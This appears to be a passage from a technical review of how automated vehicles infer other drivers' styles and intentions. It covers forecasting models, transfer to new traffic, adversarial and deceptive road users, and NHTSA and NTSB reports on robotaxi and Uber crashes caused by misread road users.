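An estimate of style is worth keeping only if behaviour in one situation helps to predict behaviour in another. Suppose that some measure of driving, such as headway, varies between drivers and also varies within each driver from one situation to the next. Let $\rho$ be the share of the total variance that comes from differences between drivers. If an observer averages the measure over $n$ separate situations, the share of the variance in that average that reflects the driver is

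$$\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The table below applies this to the shares that *Composable Driving Style* reported for lateral jerk and average speed.

| Situations observed | Lateral jerk ($\rho$ = 0.46) | Average speed ($\rho$ = 0.005) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 77% | 2% |
| 10 | 89% | 5% |
| 50 | 98% | 20% |

Most of the "drivers" behind those shares were automated planners, so the table shows how the formula behaves and is not a measurement of people. The number of situations is what counts, so ten readings taken while somebody tailgates the same lorry count as one situation. An automated car on a motorway probably sees most other drivers in one or two situations before they part.

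The drone and roadside recordings that researchers use most show each driver only once, so they can't separate a driver's habits from the circumstances of that minute. Recordings from inside customers' cars can, because they capture the same driver many times. Zink and colleagues, for example, had about 45 approaches to a slower car from each driver. Even if $\rho$ were only 0.1, differences between drivers would account for 83% of the variance in an average over 45 approaches, compared with 10% for a single approach. A manufacturer can therefore learn its own customers' styles much more easily than a car can learn the style of the driver in the next lane.

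### What a longer history adds

A longer history should help if it covers more situations, but published forecasting results don't show clearly how much. *MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) trains a model on two public collections of recorded drives. The model compresses short stretches of a path into codes and predicts the next code from the earlier ones. With five seconds of history on Argoverse 2, the closest of its six forecasts was 0.44 metres off after three seconds, compared with 0.91 metres for two seconds of history on Argoverse 1.

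The extra three seconds of history may not explain the improvement, because the datasets differ in other ways. Argoverse 1 contains only noisy positions, from which Xu and colleagues had to derive speed and heading. A fairer test would hide the first three seconds of the Argoverse 2 histories and retrain the model.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) tested a kind of memory more directly in *DeMo++*. They divided each Argoverse 2 recording into shorter consecutive scenes and let the model combine its current estimates of where a vehicle might be heading with those from earlier scenes. For positions six seconds ahead, the error of the closest of six forecasts fell from 1.27 to 1.20 metres (5%), and the error of the model's single best guess fell from 3.92 to 3.84 metres (2%). Memory helped less with choosing one future, where knowing a driver's intention ought to help most. Since the scenes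 came from the same short recordings, the test can't show what a minute of watching would add.

### Where forecasts still fail

Forecasting errors suggest that past motion does not settle what a driver will do. On the Argoverse 2 test set, MoCAR's first guess was 4.08 metres off after six seconds, while the closest of its six guesses was 1.17 metres off. If past motion settled what drivers do, the two errors would be nearly equal. Always choosing the closest guess would have removed 71% of the error. Not all of this gap comes from undecided drivers, because the closest of six guesses will beat a single guess even if the six differ only by chance.

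Turns are harder to forecast than straight driving. Xu and colleagues separated out the cases in which a road user changed direction by at least 45 degrees during the forecast period. In 28% of these, none of the six forecasts ended close enough to the true position (the usual limit is 2 metres), compared with 12% of the other cases. But only 3,007 of the 24,988 cases were turns, so about three quarters of all the misses involved road users who turned less than 45 degrees.

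Two earlier models, using the same five seconds of past motion, missed 36% and 31% of the turns. Better models are therefore still extracting more from the same history, and some of what looks like driver indecision is a limitation of the model. These figures don't show how much of the remaining error is unavoidable.

Xu and colleagues also inspected some of MoCAR's largest errors by hand. The model tends to choose a path that fits the lanes, and it failed when somebody committed to a direction late or made an uncommon manoeuvre. Zhang and colleagues show a similar case, where their model predicted that a car would continue along the road but the driver turned into an alley. They suggest adding cues such as turn signals, which a record of positions and speeds doesn't contain. In their other example, the model mishandled a complicated junction, perhaps because it hadn't learned the layout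 well or had seen too few similar cases. These are selected examples, so they don't show which kind of failure is most common.

### The ego vehicle's part in the history

The motion an automated car records is partly a response to the car itself. Suppose one driver behind a gap would yield to a merging car and another would not. If the automated car stays on the ramp and keeps its distance, both drivers may hold their speed, and their recorded motion is then the same. The likelihood in Bayes' rule is therefore $p(o\mid\theta,a)$, the probability of an observation $o$ given the driver's type $\theta$ and the automated car's action $a$. If every type responds to an action in the same way, the response gives no evidence about type.

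Suppose the automated vehicle edges toward the lane line, and that 80% of drivers who intend to yield would slow in response, compared with 10% of those who don't. If the driver was initially as likely to yield as not, the probability of yielding rises to 89% if the driver slows and falls to 18% otherwise.

Ignoring the ego vehicle's own actions can also produce a wrong estimate of another driver. If the ego vehicle cuts in sharply and the driver behind has to brake, the braking shows little about that driver's temperament. iPLAN's style encoder doesn't receive the ego vehicle's actions, so it can't directly distinguish a cautious driver from one the ego vehicle has just forced to slow down.

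### Learning how one's own behaviour changes a partner

LILI, the robot-learning method that iPLAN's design descends from, does include the robot's own behaviour. In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020) consider a robot that meets the same partner repeatedly. The partner follows one hidden strategy during each encounter but may change it afterwards in response to what the robot did. For example, if an automated car slows for no apparent reason, a commuter who often meets it may slow too, but drive around it the next time.

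LILI's encoder takes the record of the last encounter, including the robot's own actions and rewards, and produces a code for the strategy that the partner will use in the next one. The decoder takes this code, together with the robot's state and action at each step of the next encounter, and predicts the state and reward that follow. Training maximises

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\log p\left(s^{i}_{t+1},\,r^{i}_{t}\mid s^{i}_{t},\,a^{i}_{t},\,\tau^{i-1}\right)$$

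where $s$, $a$ and $r$ are the robot's states, actions and rewards in encounter $i$, and $\tau^{i-1}$ is the record of the encounter before. The decoder doesn't receive that record, which closes the loophole in iPLAN's decoder. And because the action is an input, the prediction can differ from one action to another.

The policy chooses actions based on the robot's state and the code. Xie and colleagues train it to maximise reward over all future encounters, so it can benefit from acting now in a way that leads the partner to a more convenient strategy later. They add no separate reward for influencing the partner.

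The test used two robot arms playing air hockey, in which the attacker always aimed away from where the defender had last blocked a shot. A defender trained without an estimate of the attacker's strategy blocked 44% of its last 100 shots, and LILI blocked 91%. The defender earned a bonus for blocks on the left, and LILI learned to draw 41% of the shots there, compared with about a third for a version that considered only the current encounter.

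Xie and colleagues tested only the version of LILI that doesn't try to influence its opponent against a human player, because the full version had learned to block with the edge of its paddle and was too brittle to play against people. The version they used blocked 29 of 40 shots, compared with 18 of 40 for a defender that didn't estimate its opponent's strategy. This is a good result, but it comes from one expert player. In their driving simulations, the other driver moves into whichever lane the ego vehicle last used to pass. LILI learned to anticipate this, but each of the other driver's strategies suited the ego vehicle equally well, so influencing that driver couldn't improve the ego vehicle's results.

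A later method, SILI, tries to make the partner easier to predict. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, add a reward for keeping the partner's strategy the same from one encounter to the next:

$$R_{\text{total}} = (1-\beta)\,R_{\text{task}} - \beta\, d\left(z^{j},z^{j-1}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the codes for two successive encounters, and $\beta$ sets the weight given to stability. In their driving simulation, the ego vehicle repeatedly has to pass a slower car before reaching a hazard in the centre lane. If it moves into the left lane early enough, the slower driver moves right the next time. Otherwise, that driver cuts into the lane that the ego vehicle last used. SILI was the only method in the comparison that learned to avoid every collision. However, the simulated driver always follows this rule, so SILI had a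 stable convention to learn. Wang and colleagues ran no tests with people.

LILI and SILI both assume that every partner reacts according to the same rule. *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) drops that assumption. Its GRU encoder takes the last four encounters instead of one, so that it can recognise which kind of partner the robot has met. In three simulated tasks, one of them driving, the robot trained with three partners who each reacted differently, and RILI did better on average than LILI and SILI. This is some evidence that a history covering several situations helps, although the methods also differ in other ways.

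For a new partner, RILI freezes the policy, retrains the encoder and decoder, and picks the action sequence with the highest predicted reward from those it learned earlier. Parekh and colleagues tested this on 18 people. A robot arm pushed four coloured blocks different distances across a table, and the person stacked them without knowing which tower the robot was trying to get. After 35 towers each, RILI was earning clearly more reward than SILI. However, the researchers had told each person which building rule to follow, to make sure that people differed, so they partly scripted the differences that the robot had to discover. When the blocks lay close together, people departed from their rule and stacked them at random or in a way of their own, so even a person with a fixed rule was predictable only in some situations.

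A driver at a merge doesn't get 35 attempts with the same other driver, so these methods are better suited to cars that share a commute or a depot than to cars that meet on a motorway. The exception would be if what the car learned from earlier drivers carries over to the next one.

### Waiting, probing and communicating

When a driver's past motion fits several possible next actions, a planner can wait for more evidence, as Galceran and colleagues' system had to do early in a vehicle's track. Waiting helps only if drivers with different intentions behave differently in the present conditions, and it can be slow. If each second of watching multiplied the odds that the driver will yield by 1.2, the planner would need about 12 seconds to go from 50% to 90% confidence. At 25 m/s, the car would travel 300 metres in that time, and it may reach the end of the ramp first.

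A planner can also probe, as in the example of edging toward the lane line. With the probabilities in that example, one such move gives almost as much evidence as those 12 seconds. In 2016, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues proposed actions for gathering information about a person's internal state. Xie and colleagues group that proposal with methods that simplify the range of possible intentions with hand-crafted features. They contrast LILI with earlier work on influencing people, including Sadigh and colleagues' work on driving, because LILI doesn't need the other person's reward function. A method that does need it faces the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because the car must assume how rational a driver is before it can recover a reward from the driving.

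Probing has drawbacks that waiting doesn't. If the other driver speeds up, the ego vehicle has given up some of its margin and has to move back. If the driver slows, the probe has delayed someone who might have had no reason to give way. Drivers who often meet cars that edge out and then withdraw might also learn to ignore them, as Xie and colleagues' commuter learned to avoid a car that braked for no reason. The gain from probing alone is also hard to measure, and Qi and colleagues' comparison of merging planners doesn't isolate it.

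Vehicles can avoid inferring each other's intentions by communicating. In *IntNet* (Parada, Yu and Angeloudis, 2026), simulated automated vehicles exchange messages within 60 metres. Each vehicle first sends a summary of what its sensors detect and the probabilities it gave to its possible actions at the last step. It then predicts what it will observe over the next two steps and sends the probabilities of its actions at each step. A scheduler decides which vehicles need to communicate. In one test at a junction, it cut the number of communication links by more than half without lowering the success rate.

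Parada and colleagues counted a test run as successful only if every automated vehicle reached its destination. These are the success rates, in per cent, over 100 runs. MAGIC is an earlier method in which vehicles share information about the scene but not their intentions.

| Scenario | No messages | MAGIC | IntNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 62.6 | 77.6 | 97.1 |
| Junction | 65.3 | 75.4 | 89.7 |
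| Lane merge | 10.3 | 66.1 | 93.2 |

The gain from messages is largest at the merge, where the vehicles most need to agree on who goes first. The cars without messages are a weak baseline, however, because Parada and colleagues don't describe giving them any way to estimate what the others intend, so the test doesn't compare sharing intentions with inferring them. Sharing predictions more than two steps ahead made the results worse, possibly because a vehicle's plans depend on what the others do, so its forecasts of its own actions soon become unreliable. The simulation has no delayed or lost messages, which Parada and colleagues leave to later work.

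The larger obstacle is that both vehicles need the equipment. Two of the five vehicles in the merging test had simulated human drivers, which followed the IDM and MOBIL models and sent no messages, so the automated cars still had to predict what those two would do from how they moved.

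## What happens with unfamiliar drivers, faulty tracks or deliberate deception?

Wu and colleagues warn that iPLAN's cars may drive worse on real roads if they meet driving strategies that were absent from training. Their tests can't show how much worse, because the scripted cars are normal, aggressive or conservative in both training and testing. For the test at double traffic density, the researchers also retrained iPLAN's cars in the denser traffic.

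In this simulator, every driver who accepts a half-metre gap has a usual speed of at least 35 m/s, so the encoder could forecast well by using speed to predict the gap a driver will accept. If a driver cruises at 24 m/s and tailgates at half a metre, a combination that no scripted driver has, the encoder still outputs a code of eight numbers. These are perhaps close to the numbers for a normal driver, and none of them indicates that the driver is unfamiliar. Smoothing then keeps the code steady, and the policy leaves the room that suits a normal driver. Sunberg and Kochenderfer's particle filter has a similar weakness with drivers outside its assumed range.

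Wu and colleagues suggest pre-training a behaviour model on recordings of many kinds of driving, then letting each car fine-tune it on the traffic it meets. They haven't tried this. Its value would depend on how well a model trained on one kind of traffic works in another.

### Moving a model to new traffic

*Beyond Features* (2025) compares a forecasting model trained on American city driving with one trained mostly on German driving, which included rural roads and speeds up to 150 km/h. Each model did best on its own kind of data. *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (Westny, Axelsson and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 datasets and also finds that models often fail outside the dataset they were trained on. How well a model transferred correlated strongly with a computed measure of similarity between the datasets. A company with some recordings from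 a new city could use such a measure to estimate in advance how much less accurate its forecasts would be there.

Driving datasets usually differ in their roads, drivers and sensors at once, so when a model trained on one is less accurate on another, the cause is unclear. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by dividing a single dataset, about 45,000 scenes from Waymo's recordings, in several ways. Each division kept about 15% of the scenes out of training and used them for testing. One held out the most distinctive road layouts, mainly fast, straight roads with few crossings. Another held out the scenes that scored highest for danger, such as those where several vehicles cross the path of the car being predicted. A third held out the most crowded scenes and deleted the vehicles that human labellers had judged irrelevant.

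They tested four transformers of different sizes, plus a simple model that receives only the predicted car's own past, without the map or other vehicles. The table gives the change in error from familiar to held-out scenes. The error is the distance between the predicted and recorded positions at the last step, for the closest of six forecasts. A forecast counts as a collision if it comes within 25 centimetres of another vehicle's recorded path.

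| Held-out scenes | Error, average of four transformers | Error, simple model | Collisions, average of four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.4% | +1.2% | +0.8% |
| Distinctive road layouts | +17.4% | −4.6% | −4.9% |
| Dangerous scenes | +12.9% | +3.0% | +30.0% |
| Crowded, irrelevant vehicles deleted | +23.3% | +12.3% | −24.3% |

The simple model's error fell on the distinctive road layouts, so those roads were probably not harder to forecast. The transformers' errors rose by between 8% and 37%, which suggests that what they had learned about using the map and the other vehicles didn't carry over well. They were still much more accurate than the simple model. The best of them missed by 2.9 metres on the held-out layouts, compared with 7.7 metres. Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per division, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

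In the dangerous scenes, the transformers' position errors grew by 13%, but their forecast paths collided with other vehicles 30% more often. A planner that judged these forecasts by position error alone would underestimate how much worse they had become.

Some remedies change how a model represents motion. *Beyond In-Distribution Performance* (2025) tests models across the Waymo and Argoverse 2 datasets and reports that representing paths as polynomials improves transfer. This may be partly because a smooth curve with few coefficients can't reproduce the jitter of a particular set of sensors. Xu and colleagues' model describes each short stretch of a path relative to the car's position and heading at the end of that stretch, so it encodes a left turn the same way in any city. They report strong transfer from Argoverse 2 to Argoverse 1 without retraining, although this is a fairly easy test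 because both datasets come from the same project.

Another approach is to detect that a scene is unfamiliar and drive more cautiously. Navarro and colleagues cite CARNOVEL, a 2020 benchmark by Filos and colleagues that came with a planner designed to use its own uncertainty to recognise unfamiliar scenes and recover. iPLAN could use its decoder for a similar check with little extra computation, though Wu and colleagues don't describe one. Ten steps after each forecast, the car can measure the forecast's error. If the errors for one neighbour stayed far above the usual level, the code would be a poor description of that driver, and the policy could leave more room.

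None of these tests isolates unfamiliar people. *VISTA-DZ* (2026), which concerns drivers approaching a traffic light as it changes, describes a way to do so. A random split of the data can put the same driver in both training and testing, so the design also holds out one driver at a time. It then trains and tests on every combination of simulated, real and combined driving data. iPLAN would need both kinds of test.

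### Vehicles that should not matter

A parked car on the far side of a car park shouldn't affect a forecast for the car in front. In *Causal Agents* (2022), Roelofs, Sun and colleagues tested whether irrelevant road users like this change forecasts. Five people watched each Waymo scene and marked every road user that might be influencing the recording car. The researchers deleted every road user that nobody had marked, leaving an average of 13% of those present, and forecast the recording car's path again.

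The forecast error in each scene changed, in either direction, by an average of 0.07 to 0.23 metres depending on the model, or 25% to 38% of the original error. For the MultiPath++ model, the error fell in 43% of scenes, and the average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. But in a few scenes the error changed by more than a metre, and by as much as 8 metres.

Roelofs and colleagues also found that after the deletions, some forecasts did not follow the road layout. They suggest that the models, despite having a map, had been using the irrelevant vehicles to infer where the road was. Randomly deleting stationary vehicles during training reduced the average change in one model from 0.226 to 0.183 metres and its ordinary error from 0.900 to 0.819. Training on more data also helped.

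The crowded-scene test in the table above is based on their benchmark. The simple model's error rose by 12% in that test even though it gets no data on other vehicles, so part of the transformers' 23% rise must come from crowded scenes being harder rather than from the deletions.

Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, repeated the deletions with two other models, whose errors changed by 12.7% and 17.0%. They also measured each neighbouring vehicle's effect on the error using Shapley values, which average that effect over every order in which the vehicles could be added. For example, the error might be 1.10 with no neighbours, 1.00 with only car A, 1.15 with only car B and 1.04 with both. Adding A then lowers the error by 0.10 if A comes first and by 0.11 if B is already there, so A's value is −0.105. B's value is +0.045, which means B makes the forecast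 worse.

For one model, the average error of the closest of ten forecasts was 1.12 metres with no information about neighbouring vehicles, 1.05 with information about all of them, and 0.96 with information about only those that helped. The researchers picked out the helpful vehicles using recordings of what happened next, which a car on the road wouldn't have. This method also exaggerates the gain, because some vehicles will seem to help by chance.

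Five copies of the same network, trained on the same data, differed in which vehicles improved their predictions. The differences were almost as large as if each copy's vehicles had been picked at random. A manufacturer that retrains its model could therefore end up with one that responds to different vehicles, with no change in average error to reveal it.

Jost and colleagues tried a filter that compresses information about neighbours and keeps what helps to predict a car's motion beyond what its own past shows. The gains were modest: changes after deletion fell from 12.7% to 11.6% and from 17.0% to 14.8%, and copies of a model still disagreed. *Curb Your Attention* (2024) filters more directly, using a network that infers which vehicles influence which, and reports robustness gains of up to 54% without a significant loss of accuracy.

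iPLAN's style encoder processes each neighbour separately, so an irrelevant car can't change another driver's style code. It can change the instant incentive, whose graph attention combines all the vehicles in view, and it can affect the policy, which receives them in one long list.

### When the track itself is wrong

Jost and colleagues also added two levels of random noise to the recorded tracks that two models receive. The lower level changed the models' forecast errors by only 0.75% and 1.06%. Doubling the noise roughly doubled the changes.

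An estimate of driving style may be less robust, because it depends on small differences in acceleration. In the earlier car-following example, the timid and aggressive drivers' accelerations differed by 2.1 m/s². Suppose a sensor reads a car's position $n$ times at intervals of $\Delta t$, with independent errors of typical size $\sigma$. If a program estimates a constant acceleration by fitting a curve to these readings, the typical error is

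$$\frac{2\sigma}{\Delta t^2}\sqrt{\frac{180}{n(n^2-1)(n^2-4)}}$$

With position errors of 20 centimetres and ten readings a second, one second of data gives an acceleration estimate with an error of about 1.7 m/s², nearly as large as the difference between the two drivers. Three seconds of data reduce the error to 0.1 m/s². This noise therefore mostly delays the estimate, provided the driver holds the same acceleration for that long. Errors that persist from one reading to the next would be harder to average out. A sensor that measures speed directly would do better. iPLAN's cars receive their neighbours' speeds from the simulator.

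Missing readings cause a different problem. Waymo's recordings mark every time step as valid or not, so a model can skip the gaps. iPLAN's input, as Wu and colleagues describe it, has no such marker, so a program would have to fill the gaps. Suppose a car travelling at 25 m/s disappears behind a lorry for five readings at ten a second. If the program repeats the last known position, the car appears to stop and then jump 15 metres. If it assumes constant speed, it hides any braking behind the lorry. Either way, half of the ten-step history given to the encoder and the style decoder would be invented.

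A car may also come out from behind the lorry with a new ID. iPLAN would then reset the car's code to zero, so a driver it had identified as aggressive would look ordinary. If two neighbouring cars swapped IDs, each would get the other's code, and smoothing would slow the correction. With $\eta = 0.1$, 35% of the wrong code would remain after ten steps even if every new encoder output were right. A planner with a belief could handle a broken track better, because it can reset to its starting probabilities and treat the driver as unknown.

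### Motion meant to mislead

Random noise rarely triggers a network's worst mistakes, but an attacker can search for them. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, tested such attacks on two forecasting models. The misleading car enters in front of another vehicle in recordings from German roundabouts, and turns left across oncoming traffic in driving-simulator data. In the mildest test, they altered the car's past motion by up to 25 centimetres, using the method of *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025), which keeps the motion physically possible.

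Their defence, randomized smoothing, makes 20 copies of the car's past, adds different random noise to each, and averages the resulting forecasts. A single carefully chosen movement then has less influence. These are the average errors in metres, with the best overall setting for each model:

| Model and scene | Ordinary | Misled | Ordinary, with defence | Misled, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
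| Trajectron++, roundabouts | 0.12 | 4.99 | 0.34 | 1.41 |
| Trajectron++, left turns | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ADAPT, left turns | 1.17 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

Trajectron++ was the more accurate model at roundabouts until the other car tried to mislead it, which increased its error about fortyfold. An error of 5 metres could make a car misjudge who will enter first. The main weakness is how the network processes past movement, since a change of at most 25 centimetres produces a very different forecast. Averaging forecasts over noisy copies of the input recovered most of the lost accuracy. Using noise in training as well, and adding it in a different way, reduced the error under deception to 0.49 metres.

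The defence nearly tripled the ordinary error of Trajectron++ at roundabouts, so Schumann and colleagues are right about only three rows in the table when they conclude that it reduces ordinary accuracy at most marginally. They also chose the best settings after seeing the results, whereas a manufacturer would have to choose without knowing what kind of deception to expect.

Their test assumes complete access to the forecasting network, which another driver wouldn't have. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) notes that much of the research makes this assumption, although most driving systems keep their networks hidden. Secrecy gives only partial protection, because motion that misleads one model often misleads others trained on similar data. The review also lists training on deliberately misleading examples as a defence. Zhang, Jin and colleagues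 (2026), in *TrajRS*, warn that defences without a proof often fail against more sophisticated attacks, and they extend randomized smoothing to certify how large a disturbance a pedestrian forecast can withstand. Such a certificate limits how far a disturbance can move the forecast, but it doesn't show that the original forecast was correct.

iPLAN's soft update also averages, but over time, so it would do little against a misleading movement that continues for many steps.

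### Hiding one's type

Other road users can also mislead a planner without exploiting any flaw in a network, by moving in a way that fits two types of person until the car has committed itself. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, simulated an automated car approaching someone crossing the road who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. The pedestrian can move at up to 2 m/s either way across the road, and the rider at up to 8 m/s in one direction. The car uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about which type of person it is approaching.

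If a planner considers only the more likely type of road user and assumes its belief will never change, it can end up with no safe manoeuvre left. Guarding against both types at every moment will often make it too cautious to complete its task. Hu and colleagues built a planner that accounts for how its belief will change. It ignores a type while that type's probability is below a threshold, but prepares for the probability to rise again.

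Suppose the threshold is 20% and the car gives "Segway rider" a probability of 10%. One movement that is twice as likely from a rider raises this to 18%, and a second raises it to 31%, so the car has to guard against a rider again. The plan has to leave enough room for that change. It also relies on the assumption that nobody will make a move that only a rider could make while the probability is still below the threshold.

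To train the planner, they had it drive against a simulated opponent that was learning to make it fail. They then ran 1,000 trials for each combination of planner and opponent, and counted a collision or leaving the road as a failure. These are the failure rates in the main simulation:

| Planner | Deceptive, within the assumption | Deceptive, breaking the assumption | Not deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
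| Trusts the likeliest type | 40.7% | 62.5% | 10.3% |
| Ignores unlikely types | 31.2% | 51.3% | 6.0% |
| Guards against every type | 22.3% | 8.1% | 5.2% |
| Plans for changes in its belief | 5.7% | 36.4% | 0.5% |

The new planner had by far the fewest failures as long as the opponent behaved as the planner assumed, and it usually finished about as quickly as the planner that assumed the most likely type. The new planner's failure rate rose more than sixfold when the opponent broke its assumption. The planner that guarded against every type was then much safer, but it failed to finish within ten seconds in most trials. The new planner also did best against people who weren't trying to deceive it, so planning for a change of belief seems worthwhile even if deception is rare.

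The researchers could solve a simpler version of the problem almost exactly. In that version, the new planner never failed when its assumption held, and it took 4.7 seconds on average. A planner that guarded against both types took 6.3 seconds and was just as safe. The failures in the main simulation may therefore come partly from the approximate training that the larger problem required.

There is much less evidence about deception by drivers than by people crossing the road. Hu and colleagues tested planners at one Waymo intersection, where an oncoming car suddenly turned left. Their planner, which used forecasts from a neural network, got through safely, as did one that guarded against everything. A planner that only recalculated its route from the latest forecasts crashed.

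In these simulations, a car can update its belief correctly by Bayes' rule and still crash, so the failure is in its policy. iPLAN's policy wasn't trained for this, because its scripted drivers don't change their behaviour to exploit what the learning cars have inferred about them.

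## What has followed on public roads when a car misread another road user?

The best evidence from public roads comes from official filings. A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, and describe the remedy. For a robotaxi the remedy is usually new software, which the company installs itself because it owns the fleet. In several of these reports, the company named a wrong prediction about another road user as the defect.

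### Drivers who did something else

On June 3, 2022, a driverless car run by Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving unit, was turning left across oncoming traffic. Another car was approaching at about 40 mph (64 km/h) in a lane for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. Cruise's system predicted that this car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, so the Cruise car braked hard partway through its own turn to avoid a head-on collision. The other driver left the turning lane, went straight and hit the Cruise car's rear right side.

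In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), Cruise defended the prediction as reasonable for a car in a right-turn lane, and the police put most of the blame on the other driver. The lane did make a right turn more likely, but the car's speed was evidence against one. Nobody can take an ordinary street corner at 40 mph, so every moment without braking made a turn less likely. Cruise gave no distances, so it is hard to judge how much weight the system should have given to the car's speed and lack of braking. The company stopped its whole fleet from making such left turns until it released new software on July 6. The recall covered 80 vehicles.

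On April 8, 2025, an empty robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas because the car's driver was more cautious than the robotaxi's system predicted. The car was edging out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane. According to Carrier Management (2025), the robotaxi slowed and steered right because its system predicted that the car would keep going, but the driver stopped to let it pass. No one was injured. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox blamed an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would enter the lane. Its simulations showed that the problem arose only above 40 mph. Zoox updated all 270 affected vehicles on April 16 and 17.

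A car creeping forward looks the same whether it is about to stop or pull out. The system's mistake was to assume one of the two and choose a manoeuvre that suited only that one.

### Vehicles that move in unusual ways

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo robotaxi approaching from behind in that lane wrongly predicted the pickup's motion and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) doesn't specify the path that the system predicted. Presumably the system predicted that the pickup would go roughly where its body or wheels pointed, as vehicles normally do. Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles between December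 20 and January 12.

All the cars in a fleet run the same software, so if one misreads a scene, the next will probably misread it too. The second collision shows this risk, which human drivers don't pose in the same way.

Cruise had a similar problem with an articulated bus in San Francisco on March 23, 2023. The bus pulled out of a stop ahead of a Cruise car, and its rear section blocked the car's view of its front section. The bus then slowed. The car could still sense the rear section slowing, but its software gave more weight to a prediction that the hidden front section was still moving forward and would pull the rear along. The car braked too late and ran into the back of the bus. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) attributes the fault to software the company had introduced in January. Cruise updated all 300 vehicles within two days.

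### School buses that seemed to be waiting

Waymo's cars are designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo's August 20, 2025 software release included a new method for predicting what other road users intend. After that, some cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights inferred that they were blocking it and drove on while the lights were still flashing. In one case that NHTSA investigated, the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, near children who were getting off.

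Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 citations and no collisions. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, which it had already updated between November 5 and 17. It says the remedy changed what the car does with its estimate, so that getting out of another vehicle's way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus. The description does not indicate that the estimate itself improved. This kind of fix is sensible because a car that follows a fixed rule here can misjudge the bus without breaking the law.

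The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own inquiry into Waymo's school-bus incidents in January 2026, as School Bus Fleet reported in *Waymo Scrutiny Intensifies as NTSB Launches Investigation* (2026). On November 9, NHTSA began a review, covering 2,895 vehicles, of whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March, as St-Pierre reported in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). If cars kept passing buses after the update, either the update was incomplete or the new prediction method was never the only cause.

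Other cases from 2026 don't involve a misread intention. Waymo recalled vehicles that slowed but didn't stop for flooded lanes (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026) and vehicles that drove into motorway construction zones (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). In January a Waymo in Santa Monica struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. A planner has no observation history for somebody it hasn't yet detected, so better inference from past motion may not have helped.

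### A pedestrian with no past

Investigators have published far more detail about the crash that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018. An Uber test car with a human operator was travelling at about 45 mph at night when a woman pushed her bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists what the system made of her after that:

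| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Drives along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, in turn | Next lane and standing still, in turn |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Rides along the next lane |
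| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of that type of road user. Whenever the system reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no record of movement. It assumed that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane and that unknown objects, which had no assigned goal, would stay still. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

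She was walking across the road the whole time. A constant-velocity forecast from her full track would probably have shown several seconds earlier that she was heading into the car's path. iPLAN has a milder form of the same weakness, because it loses a neighbour's style code when that neighbour gets a new ID.

The lost time mattered because the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full automatic braking. Uber limited that braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. From 44.6 mph (19.9 m/s), the car would travel 26 metres while the braking built up and another 16 before it stopped, about 42 metres in all. Without braking, it would cover that distance in 2.1 seconds. A correct forecast 2.5 seconds before the impact would therefore have left just enough room to stop, but the system recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before it.

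The car then did nothing for a second. Uber had built in this pause to keep false alarms from causing violent braking, and relied on the operator to step in. She had been looking down towards her phone, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact. The NTSB gave her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing one.

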